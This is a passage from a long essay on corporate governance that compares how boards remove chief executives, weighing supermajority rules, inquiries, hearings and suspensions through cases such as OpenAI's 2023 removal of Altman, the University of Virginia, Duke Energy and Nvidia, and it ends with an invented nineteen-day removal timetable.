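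Anthropic's officers also keep some influence over the board. Listed companies normally have independent directors nominate board members, but Anthropic is using an exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee, according to a Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

### Stability and entrenchment

The argument for a supermajority is strongest when the board is likely to split. A chief executive whose job depends on one vote has to keep every wavering director happy, which makes it hard to take unpopular decisions. A supermajority also helps the directors, because if they remove someone with two votes to spare, one of them can change their mind without leaving the rest in a minority. OpenAI's four directors had no votes to spare when Sutskever changed sides.

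Most of the removals in this history would have passed a two-thirds test. The directors who acted against Dov Charney and Mauricio Claver-Carone, for example, were unanimous. Boards seem reluctant to dismiss a chief executive while several directors still object. These cases are well known rather than representative, but they suggest that a two-thirds rule would rarely obstruct a board that had talked the matter through.

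The main objection to a supermajority rule is that it entrenches executives who ought to go. Chief executives often have a say in who joins the board. On a board of eight, a chief executive needs four loyal directors to block removal under a simple majority, but only three under a three-quarters rule. An employee who knows that the chief executive has those three votes may decide that speaking to investigators isn't worth the risk.

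A supermajority requirement does the most damage when the complaint is a loss of trust. Suppose that four of seven directors no longer believe what the chief executive tells them, and removal takes five votes. The four can still outvote the other three on the budget, but they have to rely on figures from someone they think is misleading them. They could probably win a fifth vote with proof of fraud, but they might not with a long list of small incidents, even if their distrust was justified.

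Supermajority rules for shareholder votes are often confused with those for board votes. Most of the research and figures on supermajorities concern shareholder votes, typically on changing the charter, removing directors or approving a merger. They don't show how many boards need more than a simple majority of directors to dismiss a chief executive. For example, the adviser ISS found in 2024 that only a little over a third of S&P 500 companies still used supermajority rules, and Shopifreaks cited this shareholder figure when it wrote that OpenAI's rule would put it in a minority if it went public.

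A supermajority is also easier to assemble among directors than among shareholders. Shareholder rules often count every share, voted or not, and so many small investors never vote that two thirds can be almost out of reach. All the directors on a board of seven can attend a meeting, though those who withhold their votes may be the chief executive's friends.

A supermajority requirement also gives directors no more evidence. A fifth signature in 2023 would not have shown OpenAI's directors whether Sutskever's memo was accurate. A board that wants to prevent a hasty dismissal would do better to require an inquiry and a hearing, and to use a higher threshold only as a supplement.

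If the board adopts a supermajority requirement, it should count the directors in office who have no personal stake in the result, and specify how to treat abstentions. It should also check who can change the rule. If a simple majority can amend the bylaws, it may be able to delete the requirement and dismiss the chief executive at the same meeting. The board should also specify whether the rule covers suspension. If a simple majority could put the chief executive on paid leave, but final removal required two thirds, a divided board could secure the evidence before a minority could block it.

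## Do removals without due process come undone?

A voting rule can block a chief executive's removal, but it can't ensure that a removal lasts. The usual practical argument for an inquiry, a hearing and stated reasons is that a removal without them won't last.

A removal can end in three ways. The board or a court may reverse it. It may stand but have serious consequences, such as a large settlement, a second inquiry or the loss of the directors' own seats. Or it may stand and lead only to severance pay and an ordinary lawsuit. In the summer of 2012, two American boards forced out their leaders within a month of each other, both with almost no warning. One board had to take its president back after sixteen days, while the other's removal stood but was expensive.

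### The University of Virginia

On June 8, 2012, Helen Dragas, the rector (board chair) of the University of Virginia, and her deputy, Mark Kington, asked the university's president, Teresa Sullivan, to resign. They told her that a majority of the board wanted her out and that she had no support among the faculty, and they gave her twenty-four hours to answer. The request surprised Sullivan, but she agreed because she thought a public fight would harm the university.

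Dragas had collected the votes by speaking to each board member separately over several weeks, and only one disagreed outright, according to *College and University Governance* (2013), an investigation by the American Association of University Professors (AAUP). Others went along because they assumed Dragas knew more than they did. None of them asked for a meeting or spoke to Sullivan, and they ignored the procedure for evaluating presidents that the board had adopted seven months earlier. On June 10 a committee of three accepted the resignation on behalf of the whole board, and the board's rules would have allowed just two members to do so.

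The announcement quoted Sullivan as saying she had "a philosophical difference of opinion" with the board. She later told the AAUP's investigators that she didn't know what the difference was, and that she and Dragas had settled on the phrase because the press release needed a reason. On the day of the announcement, Dragas explained to deans and vice presidents that the university faced hard financial choices, had to raise faculty pay, and needed a strategic plan, a response to online teaching and a bolder leader. When professors asked for details, she declined, citing the confidentiality of employee evaluations. She didn't publish a list of ten challenges until June 21.

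Some of these reasons did not hold up well. When the university appointed Sullivan, it told her not to write a strategic plan, because the faculty was tired of plans that nobody carried out. The AAUP also found the university's finances sound, and the university's professors had been experimenting with online teaching for about twenty years. The AAUP represents professors, who had an obvious interest in the dispute, and the board declined to meet its investigators. But the point about the strategic plan is hard to dismiss, and Sullivan could have made it in five minutes if the board had called a meeting and invited her.

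The faculty senate said the decision had "blindsided" it, and on June 17 it voted no confidence in the board. The next day about two thousand people rallied outside while Sullivan defended her record to the board in private and released a fourteen-page statement. After two in the morning, the board named Carl Zeithaml interim president anyway. Kington resigned within hours. On June 22 Zeithaml suspended talks about taking the job. Virginia's governor, who appoints the board, told its members to settle Sullivan's future on June 26 or he would ask them all to resign, but he did not tell them what to decide. They reinstated her unanimously, with Dragas's support.

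Dragas had conceded by then that "we did the right thing, the wrong way". The professors' complaints suggest that procedure mattered a great deal to them, but they also disagreed with the decision itself. Sullivan's argument that a university cannot make sweeping changes without its faculty's agreement was bound to appeal to them. The board might have faced a revolt even after a careful review, although it might also have decided after such a review not to remove her.

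The removal failed, but Dragas, who led it, kept her authority for another year. The governor reappointed her to the board, the legislature confirmed her in January 2013, and she remained rector until that June, according to Higher Ed Dive.

The removal also led the university's accreditor, the Southern Association of Colleges and Schools, to put it on a year's warning in December 2012. The warning was serious because students at an unaccredited university can't get most federal aid, but the university never lost its accreditation. The accreditor's president, Belle Wheelan, said the university appeared to have broken a rule against control by a minority of the board and a rule requiring a policy on the faculty's role in governance (eCampus News' *University of Virginia warned after failed ouster of president* (2012)). The board had replied that the process was "embarrassing and regrettable"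 but that its members had known of the removal and consented to it.

The accreditor lifted the warning in December 2013, after the board changed its rules. The board's executive committee now needs three members for a quorum. University of Virginia's *Agency Moves U.Va. Back to Unblemished Accreditation* quotes the most important change, which requires a vote at a regular meeting or a special one called for the purpose. Under a state statute, removing a president takes two thirds of all the members, but a "requested resignation", which is what Dragas obtained, takes only a majority. The board must also discuss a president's contract in an open meeting, according to the student newspaper (The Cavalier Daily's *University no longer on 'warning' status* (2013)).

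The two-thirds threshold would probably not have prevented Sullivan's removal, since only one member had objected outright. The requirement to meet might have prevented it, because members who had each deferred to Dragas in private would have found out how little the others knew.

### Duke Energy

Duke Energy, an electric utility based in North Carolina, agreed to buy its neighbor, Progress Energy, for $13.7 billion. For eighteen months the two companies promised that Progress's chief executive, Bill Johnson, would run the combined business. The merger closed on July 2, 2012, and within hours the board replaced him with Duke's chief executive, James Rogers.

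The state's utilities commission, which had approved the merger while the companies were making that promise, opened an investigation. It could have reversed its approval, but its six members voted unanimously to settle (WRAL's *Utilities Commission, AG approve settlements in Duke Energy probe*). Duke agreed to extra savings for customers, made commitments on jobs in Progress's home city, and promised to look for a new chief executive (WRAL's *Duke Energy to seek new CEO to settle merger investigation*). The directors therefore had to replace the man they had preferred to Johnson, though Johnson did not get his job back.

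Shareholders sued, alleging that the companies had misled them about who would be in charge. Duke settled for $146 million, most of it covered by insurers, and set aside $26 million for the rest, according to Fox Business' *Duke Energy settles lawsuit over post-merger ouster of its CEO in 2012*. The company and its directors denied wrongdoing, as Utility Dive noted. In 2016 a judge ruled that directors must face a separate claim that they acted in bad faith by hiding their plan, and Duke settled that claim for another $27 million (Insurance Journal (2016)). The two settlements totaled $173 million, a little over 1% of the merger price.

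Duke's opponents had much less leverage than Sullivan's. The strongest action the commission could take was to undo a merger that had already closed, which would have punished customers and employees along with the directors. Shareholders could get compensation without Johnson's return. The board also had an experienced successor who already ran the larger of the two companies. The outsiders' main grievance was that Duke had deceived them, which an inquiry into Johnson's performance and a fair hearing for him would not have addressed.

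### Why did OpenAI's removal fail?

OpenAI's directors gave in because nearly all the staff threatened to leave. The lack of an inquiry or stated reasons is one explanation for the staff's anger, and they complained about "the process" in their letter. But there are at least four other explanations, and some would have applied however carefully the board had acted.

The planned share sale gave many employees a reason to want Sam Altman back whether or not he had lied to the board. Ilya Sutskever, the director who changed sides, testified that on the Saturday after the dismissal he was not concerned about losing his equity (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). At the trial, he said he had signed the staff letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). For most employees, the wish to save the company can't be separated from the financial motive,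 because saving the company also saved their shares. Professors at the University of Virginia revolted with no shares to protect, but without the near-unanimous threat to leave that OpenAI's staff made.

Microsoft's offer of jobs made the staff's threat believable, but it came on Monday, two days after news outlets first reported that the board was trying to bring Altman back. The offer may explain why the directors' position collapsed so completely, but not why it was already weak on Saturday.

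The directors badly misjudged how employees felt about Altman. Sutskever testified that he had expected them to be more or less indifferent, and the other directors were in a worse position to know. He recalled seeing Tasha McCauley at the offices about as often as the board met, and he believed that Helen Toner lived at least partly in Washington, across the country. He had not talked often with either of them before the 2023 discussions about Altman.

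An inquiry might have corrected this mistake incidentally, because lawyers who interview thirty employees about a chief executive's honesty will also learn whether those employees would leave with him. The directors could still have removed him, but they would have prepared for opposition.

**The successor.** Mira Murati, the interim chief executive, spent her few days in the post working for Altman's return. In June 2026 she told a Bloomberg conference that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese news report. Her account is flattering to her, but nobody disputes that she supported Altman. The directors then turned to Emmett Shear, an outsider whom the staff had no reason to follow. Duke's board had Rogers ready to take over, and the directors of Allegro, the software company that dismissed its founder the same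 year, had lined up one of their own members. At the University of Virginia, the removal had nearly failed once Zeithaml stepped back.

The lack of a successor is also partly a failure of procedure. Murati had wanted the directors to justify the decision more fully, and she might have been willing to defend it to her colleagues if a lawyer's report had confirmed even three or four of the alleged lies. It is harder to say whether a report would have kept Sutskever's support. He never said that he had stopped believing the accusations, only that he feared for the company, so findings would have kept his support only if they had first calmed the staff.

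There is also some evidence that an investigation's findings would not have been enough to make Altman's removal last. In 2026 Murati, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley all criticized his honesty in sworn testimony, and he kept his job. The comparison is loose, because by then he had a friendlier board and three more years of success. But it suggests that many people who needed Altman were willing to accept him despite the accusations.

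Staff and investors had the power to reverse Altman's removal because the company depended on him, and the directors' silence gave them no reason to hold back. A full inquiry would have dealt with the silence but done little about the dependence. It might have reduced the revolt from almost everyone to half the company. A determined board with a credible successor could perhaps have survived that, though nobody can know whether these directors would have.

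### Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia

A more recent reversal had less to do with employees. Jensen Huang, who co-founded the chipmaker Nvidia and ran it for 33 years, resigned in mid-November 2026 after reports of several affairs, one of them with a woman whom US intelligence suspected of working for China. The company's announcement gave no reason for his departure, according to 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article from a Chinese business magazine. The finance chief, Colette Kress, stepped in while the board looked for a permanent successor. On the company's earnings call, the chairman said the board did not intend to bring Huang back.

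Less than a week later, on November 23, the board reinstated Huang. Nolan (2026), in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*, reported that the directors had taken advice from senior US officials and were confident that he posed no risk to national security. President Trump had called for Huang's return and took credit for it. Current and former staff, investors and other technology executives had signed a petition. Huamani and Madhani (2026), in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, reported that Nvidia's shares rose 33% when trading opened that morning but remained far below their October peak.

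Like Sullivan, Huang resigned and was not formally dismissed. Nvidia's internal investigation was still running both when he left and when he came back, so the directors had no findings to defend his departure and only the government's assurance to justify his return. His supporters mostly argued that Nvidia and the technology industry needed him, and few seem to have objected that the board had treated him unfairly. Nvidia's dependence on Huang therefore seems to explain his return better than the board's procedure does.

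### What the research measures

Economists and management scholars have studied thousands of forced departures, but mainly to learn why boards dismiss chief executives. Robert Parrino's *CEO Turnover and Outside Succession* (1997) introduced a method for identifying forced departures that many later studies adopted. Companies rarely admit to firing anyone, so Parrino used press reports. He counted a departure as forced if the press reported that it was, or if the executive was under 60 and left without a usual explanation such as illness, another job or a retirement announced well in advance.

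Dirk Jenter and Fadi Kanaan used this kind of classification in *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation* (2015), a study of 3,365 changes of chief executive between 1993 and 2009. They found that boards are more likely to dismiss chief executives when the whole industry does badly, which the executive can't control. This somewhat supports the idea that boards make mistakes a more careful appraisal might catch. But the study measures share prices and departures, so it can't show whether boards that held an inquiry made fewer mistakes.

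Richard Gentry and colleagues classified the reasons in more detail in *A Database of CEO Turnover and Dismissal in S&P 1500 Firms* (2021), separating dismissals for poor performance from those over legal or personal conduct. But the database doesn't record whether the directors hired outside lawyers or heard from the executive. McDonald's, which commissioned an inquiry before dismissing its chief executive, would look the same in such data as a company whose board acted on a rumor.

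These studies are also badly suited to finding reversals. They often use yearly records of who held the job, so a chief executive who leaves one week and returns the next may not show up as having left. They cover only listed companies, which excludes OpenAI, the University of Virginia and the Inter-American Development Bank.

### The removals nobody hears about

Without such data, people argue from famous cases, and a removal often becomes famous because it was reversed. Suppose boards carry out 1,000 removals without an inquiry and 10 of them, or 1%, are reversed. If the press covers all 10 but only 20 of the 990 that stand, anyone who collects press reports will find 30 cases and conclude that a third of such removals are reversed.

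This would also exaggerate the failure rate for careful boards, so a comparison between careful and careless boards might still be roughly right. The bigger problem is that outsiders usually learn what a board did only after something has gone wrong. The public knows that Sutskever did not speak to several of the people named in his memo only because Elon Musk sued the company and lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath. Journalists obtained the Virginia board's emails through freedom-of-information requests during the uproar. When a removal goes smoothly, nobody asks whether the directors checked their facts. Outsiders therefore never hear about some of the boards that skipped every step and had no trouble, which makes skipping steps look more dangerous than it is.

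The executive's power may also explain both the skipped hearing and the reversal. Boards are most tempted to skip the hearing when the executive is powerful, and powerful executives are also the most able to come back. OpenAI's directors, for example, kept their plan secret because they feared what Altman would do if he found out. A study could therefore find that removals without hearings are reversed more often, even if hearings made no difference.

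### Fourteen removals compared

The table sets out the removals in order of outcome. "Unknown" means that the public accounts don't settle the point.

| Case | Inquiry before removal | Hearing before removal | Reasons given | Notice to directors | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Altman (2023) | No full inquiry | None | One general charge | None to Altman or Brockman | Reversed within five days |
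| University of Virginia, Sullivan (2012) | None | None; heard eight days after the announcement | Vague, then fuller | No full board meeting | Reversed after 16 days |
| Nvidia, Huang (2026) | Unfinished | Unknown | None in the announcement | Unknown | Reversed within two weeks |
| QLess, Grauman (2019) | None | None | Unknown | One director tricked into attending | Undone by a court |
| Altumind, Mudili and Naderi (2025) | None known | None | Partial | Agenda hid the vote | Undone by a court |
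| Duke Energy, Johnson (2012) | None known | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Stood; $173 million in settlements |
| McDonald's, Easterbrook (2019) | Outside lawyers, but shallow | Interviewed | Breach of policy | Unknown | Stood; second inquiry and long litigation |
| American Apparel, Charney (2014) | Outside lawyers, twice | Promised; he says he didn't get it | Detailed letter | Unknown | Stood; most of the directors left |
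| Allegro, Klaassen (2012) | None | Warned, but not heard before the vote | Unknown | None required; false pretext | Stood after a lawsuit |
| Market Basket, Demoulas (2025) | Outside lawyers | Written concerns and an interview | Detailed | Voting rules followed | Stood after a trial |
| QLess, Bäcker (2019) | Outside lawyers | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Stood; a court undid his comeback |
| Hewlett-Packard, Hurd (2010) | Outside and in-house lawyers | Unknown | Fairly specific | Unknown | Stood; lawsuits over records |
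| Inter-American Development Bank, Claver-Carone (2022) | Outside lawyers | Interviewed, but not shown the report | Specific findings | He says nobody told him of the final vote | Stood |
| Nestlé, Freixe (2025) | Internal, then outside lawyers | Unknown | Specific | Unknown | Stood |

The inquiry column at first appears to support the advisers strongly. All seven removals that became final after a completed inquiry lasted, while five of the seven without one did not. If these were a random sample of removals, a gap that large would arise by chance only about one time in fifty.

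These cases are far from a random sample, and the pattern in the table has other possible explanations. Judges undid the removals at QLess and Altumind because directors had misled their colleagues, which even a flawless inquiry would not have cured. Most of the boards that investigated were also dealing with a specific accusation, such as an affair with a subordinate or improper expenses, which is easier to prove and to explain to staff than a loss of trust or a disagreement over strategy. These removals may therefore have lasted because of the type of complaint rather than the inquiry. Market Basket is the best evidence against this reading, because its directors had lost trust in a popular and successful chief executive, investigated, and won. But it is only one case, and the company's controlling shareholders, unlike OpenAI's investors, had a say in who sat on the board.

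Fourteen cases can still rule out some sweeping claims. A removal can hold without an inquiry, as Duke's and Allegro's did, and can be expensive even with one, as at McDonald's. Staff with no money at stake can force a reversal, as they did in Virginia. To measure how much an inquiry or a hearing improves the odds, a researcher would need a list of dismissals drawn up without regard to how they ended, and would then have to find out what each board did before it voted. That information is mostly in minutes and lawyers' files, which boards seldom let anyone see.

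## How fast can a fair removal be?

Boards that skip an inquiry or a hearing often believe they can't wait, and sometimes they are right. But directors can call a removal urgent either because the organization is in danger or because their own plan is. Only danger to the organization is a good reason to act before checking the facts.

### What urgency justifies

In some cases, a director can say what will be worse in a week if the board does not act now. An executive may be harassing staff or paying bribes, and will continue until someone intervenes. An executive who suspects an inquiry may delete files or coach witnesses. Or the organization may be about to do something it cannot undo, such as selling a subsidiary or publishing the weights of an AI model.

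Even then, the board may not need to dismiss anyone at once. Investigators can copy files before anyone deletes them, and directors can pass a resolution to postpone a sale. If investigators discover ongoing wrongdoing, Murphy and Hitchcock would have the board consider stopping it immediately, after weighing whether that would compromise the rest of the inquiry. The board can stop bribes, for example, before deciding whom to dismiss over them.

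Directors may also hurry because they fear losing their majority if a colleague wavers or a vacant seat goes to a friend of the chief executive. The fear can be reasonable, since a board that loses that majority may also lose its ability to supervise the executive. But voting sooner doesn't make the accusations better founded, and a director who would change sides after hearing the executive's answer may have good reason to.

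### Was OpenAI's removal urgent?

Ilya Sutskever had considered removing Sam Altman for at least a year before the directors acted. Helen Toner told The TED AI Show in 2024 that two executives brought their complaints to the board in October 2023, and that the directors had been discussing a dismissal for more than a month. The public evidence does not clearly show that waiting from mid-November until early December would have made anything worse. The directors could act when they did because enough board members had left to make a majority for removal possible.

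That majority was fragile, with exactly four votes out of six. Altman had also been discussing whether Toner should leave. But if removing a director took a majority of all six, he and Greg Brockman would have needed two more votes to remove her, so the four were safe as long as they stayed together. The main risk was that one of them would change sides, as Sutskever did a few days later.

Lack of time doesn't explain why nobody checked Sutskever's memo. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said that speaking to the people it named had not occurred to him. He had fully believed what Mira Murati told him, and had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". A call to Jason Kwon about the GPT-4 Turbo review would have taken an hour. It might also have alerted Altman, which is a reason to plan such calls carefully and be ready to suspend the chief executive.

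### Stopping an executive without dismissing one

The law firm Skadden (2021) advises directors to consider in the first few days whether to suspend an accused executive or limit the executive's authority. A board can combine several such measures, but each has weaknesses.

The mildest interim measure is a hold on specified decisions. The board can require its own approval before anyone releases a model, signs a financing deal or dismisses a witness. But someone other than the chief executive has to report whether people are respecting the hold. OpenAI's directors believed that Altman had misinformed them about safety reviews, so a hold on releases would have needed another officer who reported straight to them. Some holds would also anger employees, and pausing the planned sale of their shares might itself have provoked a revolt.

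A board can also limit what the executive may do, for example by forbidding them to fire anyone, spend above a set amount or discuss the inquiry with witnesses. The executive keeps the title, and outsiders may notice nothing. But subordinates who don't know about the limits will go on following the executive's orders, and telling them about the limits reveals the inquiry.

Cutting off access to company systems prevents the executive from deleting records there, but not from deleting them on personal phones. It also takes away old messages that the executive needs to answer the accusations. Investigators can solve this by copying all the records and giving the executive read-only access or a set of the relevant emails.

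If the executive steps aside altogether, someone has to take over. Market Basket and Nvidia chose their finance chiefs. Kroger, an American supermarket chain, chose one of its directors, Ronald Sargent, who had previously run the office-supplies retailer Staples. A director who takes the job should not then judge the case, which can leave a small board without a vote it needs.

Paid leave is the strongest measure short of dismissal. Murphy and Hitchcock call it "an extreme but often necessary measure". They would consider it when the evidence already points strongly to misconduct, when the complaint involves harassment or discrimination, or when the executive is obstructing the inquiry. They want the audit committee to decide with independent counsel.

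Market Basket's board used leave to prevent a feared work stoppage. On May 28, 2025, it suspended Arthur T. Demoulas and five other employees, according to WBUR (2025). Removing the suspected organizers along with their leader made practical sense, but it meant suspending five more people before anyone had investigated them. Demoulas's spokesperson called the inquiry "a farcical cover for a hostile takeover", CBS News reported. The judge upheld the suspensions and Demoulas's dismissal, according to Boston 25 News.

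Putting a chief executive on leave can set off the revolt that the board fears. Employees may assume that a suspended chief executive will never return. The directors will have no findings to show them yet, but they can say who is investigating, what the question is and when they expect to decide. Skadden tells boards not to be afraid to say "We don't know yet". That answer may satisfy staff for a week or two, but it will sound evasive after two months.

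### How long inquiries take

The table gives the approximate length of inquiries whose dates are public. Some lengths are measured from the complaint and others from the board's decision to investigate, so small differences mean little.

| Case | Main question | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| McDonald's, first inquiry (2019) | A relationship with one employee | 8 days |
| Kroger (2025) | The chief executive's personal conduct | 10 days |
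| McDonald's, second inquiry (2020) | A relationship with another employee | 3 weeks at most |
| Hewlett-Packard (2010) | Harassment and expenses | 5 to 10 weeks |
| BP, second inquiry (2023) | Whether the chief executive had misled the board about relationships | About a week to his resignation, then 3 months to a finding |
| American Apparel, first inquiry (2014) | Many allegations over several years | 3 months |
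| OpenAI, WilmerHale's review (2023–24) | Altman's dismissal and the loss of trust behind it | 3 months |
| Market Basket (2025) | A planned walkout and a loss of trust | More than 3 months, including mediation |
| Inter-American Development Bank (2022) | A relationship and a pay rise | About 6 months |

Kroger's board learned of a problem with its chief executive, Rodney McMullen, on February 21, 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the board hired outside counsel, put a special committee in charge and announced his departure on March 3. The case shows that a board can use independent counsel and a committee and still finish in ten days, though outsiders can't tell how thorough the inquiry was. McDonald's first inquiry was faster, but it missed the evidence on the company's own servers.

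Bernard Looney's departure from BP, the British oil company, is the closest match for a complaint that a chief executive misled the board. In May 2022 an anonymous source made allegations about his relationships with colleagues. Looney disclosed a small number of them, and the company found no breach of its code of conduct, according to Energy Voice. A different complainant came forward in September 2023, and the board opened a second inquiry. Looney resigned the following week, accepting that he had not been fully transparent, NZ Herald reported. Three months later, on December 13, the board concluded that he had knowingly misled it, dismissed him without notice and stopped his pay (BusinessLive (2023)).

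The longer inquiries in the table mostly dealt with many incidents or with a loss of trust, which fits Leblanc's estimate of sixty to ninety days. *The Investigations Playbook*, by Carlin, Fischman and Rhee, three lawyers at Paul Weiss, says that some problems take only hours to contain, while others require interviews, document collection and specialist consultants. It advises counsel to first work out which kind of problem the company has and whether it faces a deadline, such as an annual report due the next week.

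An investigation that a board announces publicly may not get the time it needs. On Sunday, November 8, 2026, Nvidia's board announced that it would investigate Jensen Huang's relationship with a technology executive. Nvidia said that within days its independent directors had hired Joon Kim, a former acting US attorney, and the law firm Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader* (Martin, 2026) reports that some of the company's resellers were already hearing from uneasy customers and that at least one customer had paused a purchase. On Wednesday The New York Times reported a second relationship, with a vice president who worked directly under Huang, and on Thursday the board announced Huang's resignation.

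The board had hired its investigators about as fast as anyone could, but Huang was back eleven days later, before they had finished. *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reported that some governance experts then called for the directors to resign. The directors could not have forced Huang to stay, but starting the investigation quietly might have given the lawyers a few weeks before customers began to worry.

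### What can a board safely cut?

Boards can save the most time by preparing before any complaint arrives. A board that still has to find a law firm, check its conflicts and negotiate its fee can easily lose a week. Tapestry Networks' *Special investigations* reports that audit committee chairs from large European companies, meeting in Paris in 2019, recommended choosing the legal team in advance. Luke Dembosky, a partner at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, urged directors to rehearse for a crisis and decide beforehand how they would communicate.

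Once the inquiry begins, the directors can narrow the question. One committee chair advised, "Be very specific on questions", and warned against letting investigators pursue unrelated misconduct. Lawyers can also hold several interviews at once by video. Murphy and Hitchcock recommend this because witnesses usually talk to each other, even when lawyers firmly ask them not to, but it also saves days. Dembosky would replace frequent ad hoc briefings for directors with a few scheduled ones.

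A long report can wait, provided the directors have a few pages that state each allegation, the evidence on both sides and the conclusion. The study of what allowed the misconduct can probably wait too. Skadden advises boards to look at root causes early because they affect the choice of discipline. That is sensible if other managers may be involved, but a board with a single allegation against one person can usually decide first and study the causes afterward.

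Some steps are much harder to drop. Investigators have to search records that the executive doesn't control and speak to someone with firsthand knowledge of each allegation that might decide the vote. BP's first inquiry shows the risk of relying on what the executive chooses to disclose. The executive needs to see the main evidence and answer it, and somebody has to check the answer. The board also has to follow its own rules on notice and voting, because a mistake there can undo everything else.

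### A removal in nineteen days

The following case is invented, and its timetable is a rough estimate. An AI nonprofit has six directors: the chief executive, a co-founder who works there and four unpaid outsiders. Special meetings require 48 hours' notice. Suspending or removing the chief executive takes four votes. The year before, the board chose a law firm with no ties to management and authorized any two outside directors to hire the firm and order staff to preserve records.

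In March the chief executive told the board that outside testers had completed a safety review of a new model, and the directors approved its release. In September a senior engineer shows two of the outside directors an email in which the testers said they had stopped halfway. A more powerful model is due for release in four weeks. Two of the outside directors joined the board after March, so they did not hear the chief executive's statement.

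| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 (Monday) | The two directors call the law firm. On its instructions, the head of IT security copies the chief executive's mailbox and the testing records, and switches off automatic deletion. |
| 2 (Tuesday) | Lawyers interview the engineer and the testers by video. All six directors get notice of a meeting on Thursday about the accuracy of the March statement and possible paid leave for the chief executive. |
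| 4 (Thursday) | The chief executive argues against leave. The four outsiders vote for up to three weeks of it, put the new model on hold and appoint an acting chief executive who agreed the night before. The two newer directors will oversee the inquiry. Staff learn what the question is and when the board expects to decide. |
| 5–9 | Lawyers read the emails and board papers, and interview nine people, including the directors who were present in March. |
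| 10 (Wednesday) | The chief executive receives the concerns in writing, with the testers' email and copies of relevant messages, and has until Monday to reply. |
| 15 (Monday) | The chief executive replies in writing and in an interview: the head of safety had said by phone, the day before the March meeting, that the review was complete. |
| 16 (Tuesday) | The head of safety confirms the call. But the lawyers also find a message, sent nine days after it, in which the head of safety corrected the mistake. The chief executive read the message and never told the board. |
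| 17 (Wednesday) | Every director receives four pages of findings and notice that Friday's meeting will vote on removal. |
| 19 (Friday) | The chief executive responds to the findings in person and leaves the room. The four outsiders vote for removal. They explain the reasons to the acting chief executive and senior managers, and then publish the allegation, the chief executive's answer and the finding. |

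Without the reply, the board would have announced that the chief executive lied in March, which was false. The chief executive had instead left the directors misinformed for six months after learning the truth. Some directors might think that justified dismissal and others might prefer a warning, but they would be debating something that happened. Waiting for the reply also carried little risk, because the chief executive had no official power after the fourth day and the new model was on hold.

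### Where the timetable could break down

The most dangerous period is between Tuesday and Thursday of the first week. The chief executive learns from the notice that something is wrong, and all four outsiders must still vote for the suspension. If one of them is persuaded to wait, the suspension fails and the chief executive stays in charge, knowing roughly what the complaint is and perhaps guessing who made it. The inquiry can continue because the lawyers will have copied the records by then, but the witnesses will be more frightened and the engineer will need protection.

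The staff could revolt on the fourth day. Before suspending anyone, the outsiders should decide what they would do if half the employees threatened to leave, including whether they would give in, and ask the acting chief executive the same question. They might offer to finish the inquiry sooner or let employees' representatives meet the lawyers.

According to Skadden, further reports often follow once serious allegations become known. If six more employees describe six other incidents, nineteen days won't be enough to investigate them. The board can vote on the original allegation alone, if it is serious enough, or extend the leave and run a longer inquiry. It should not remove the chief executive for the March statement while privately relying on six accounts that nobody has checked.

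The evidence may also be inconclusive. Perhaps the call took place on a personal phone, the head of safety doesn't remember it, and the correcting message never existed. The directors would then have to either reinstate the chief executive they had publicly suspended or dismiss him or her for loss of trust. They may have the legal power to dismiss, but they would have to admit that the inquiry did not prove a lie.

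The example assumes four volunteers who can give up most of three weeks and a nonprofit that can pay a law firm to work at that speed. Many small boards have neither the time nor the money, and might need five or six weeks for the same steps.

### If the board gets only one chance

Some would say that a timetable like this overlooks how much power a founder can have over the board. The founder may have hired most of the staff and brought in most of the money, and the outside directors have other jobs and depend on the founder for information. They may wait a year, as Sutskever did, until they have the votes. If they then begin with a suspension, the founder has two weeks to win over one director. Dov Charney used his suspension from American Apparel to buy more of its shares. With a dismissal, the board has at least made its decision before anyone else learns of it.

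This argument is strongest when the founder can lawfully replace the directors. A founder who controls most of the votes can do so even while on paid leave. The directors may therefore have to investigate as much as they can in secret and then dismiss the founder at the first valid meeting. Secrecy limits them to documents and people who have already come forward, but those sources can still confirm or disprove a good deal.

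The argument is weaker for OpenAI's directors, because Altman could not vote them out. They had also discussed his removal for weeks, apparently without his finding out. They could have used that time to have lawyers check the memo's main claims against documents and to ask Murati for her own written account. They could then have suspended him and questioned the remaining witnesses while he was away.

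A suspension might have failed too. But acting quickly kept the directors' majority together only until the vote, and it broke up within days. If four directors can't stay together for two weeks while lawyers check their reasons, they are unlikely to stay together when several hundred employees demand to know them. A board that gets only one chance has even more reason to check its evidence and prepare its explanation beforehand.
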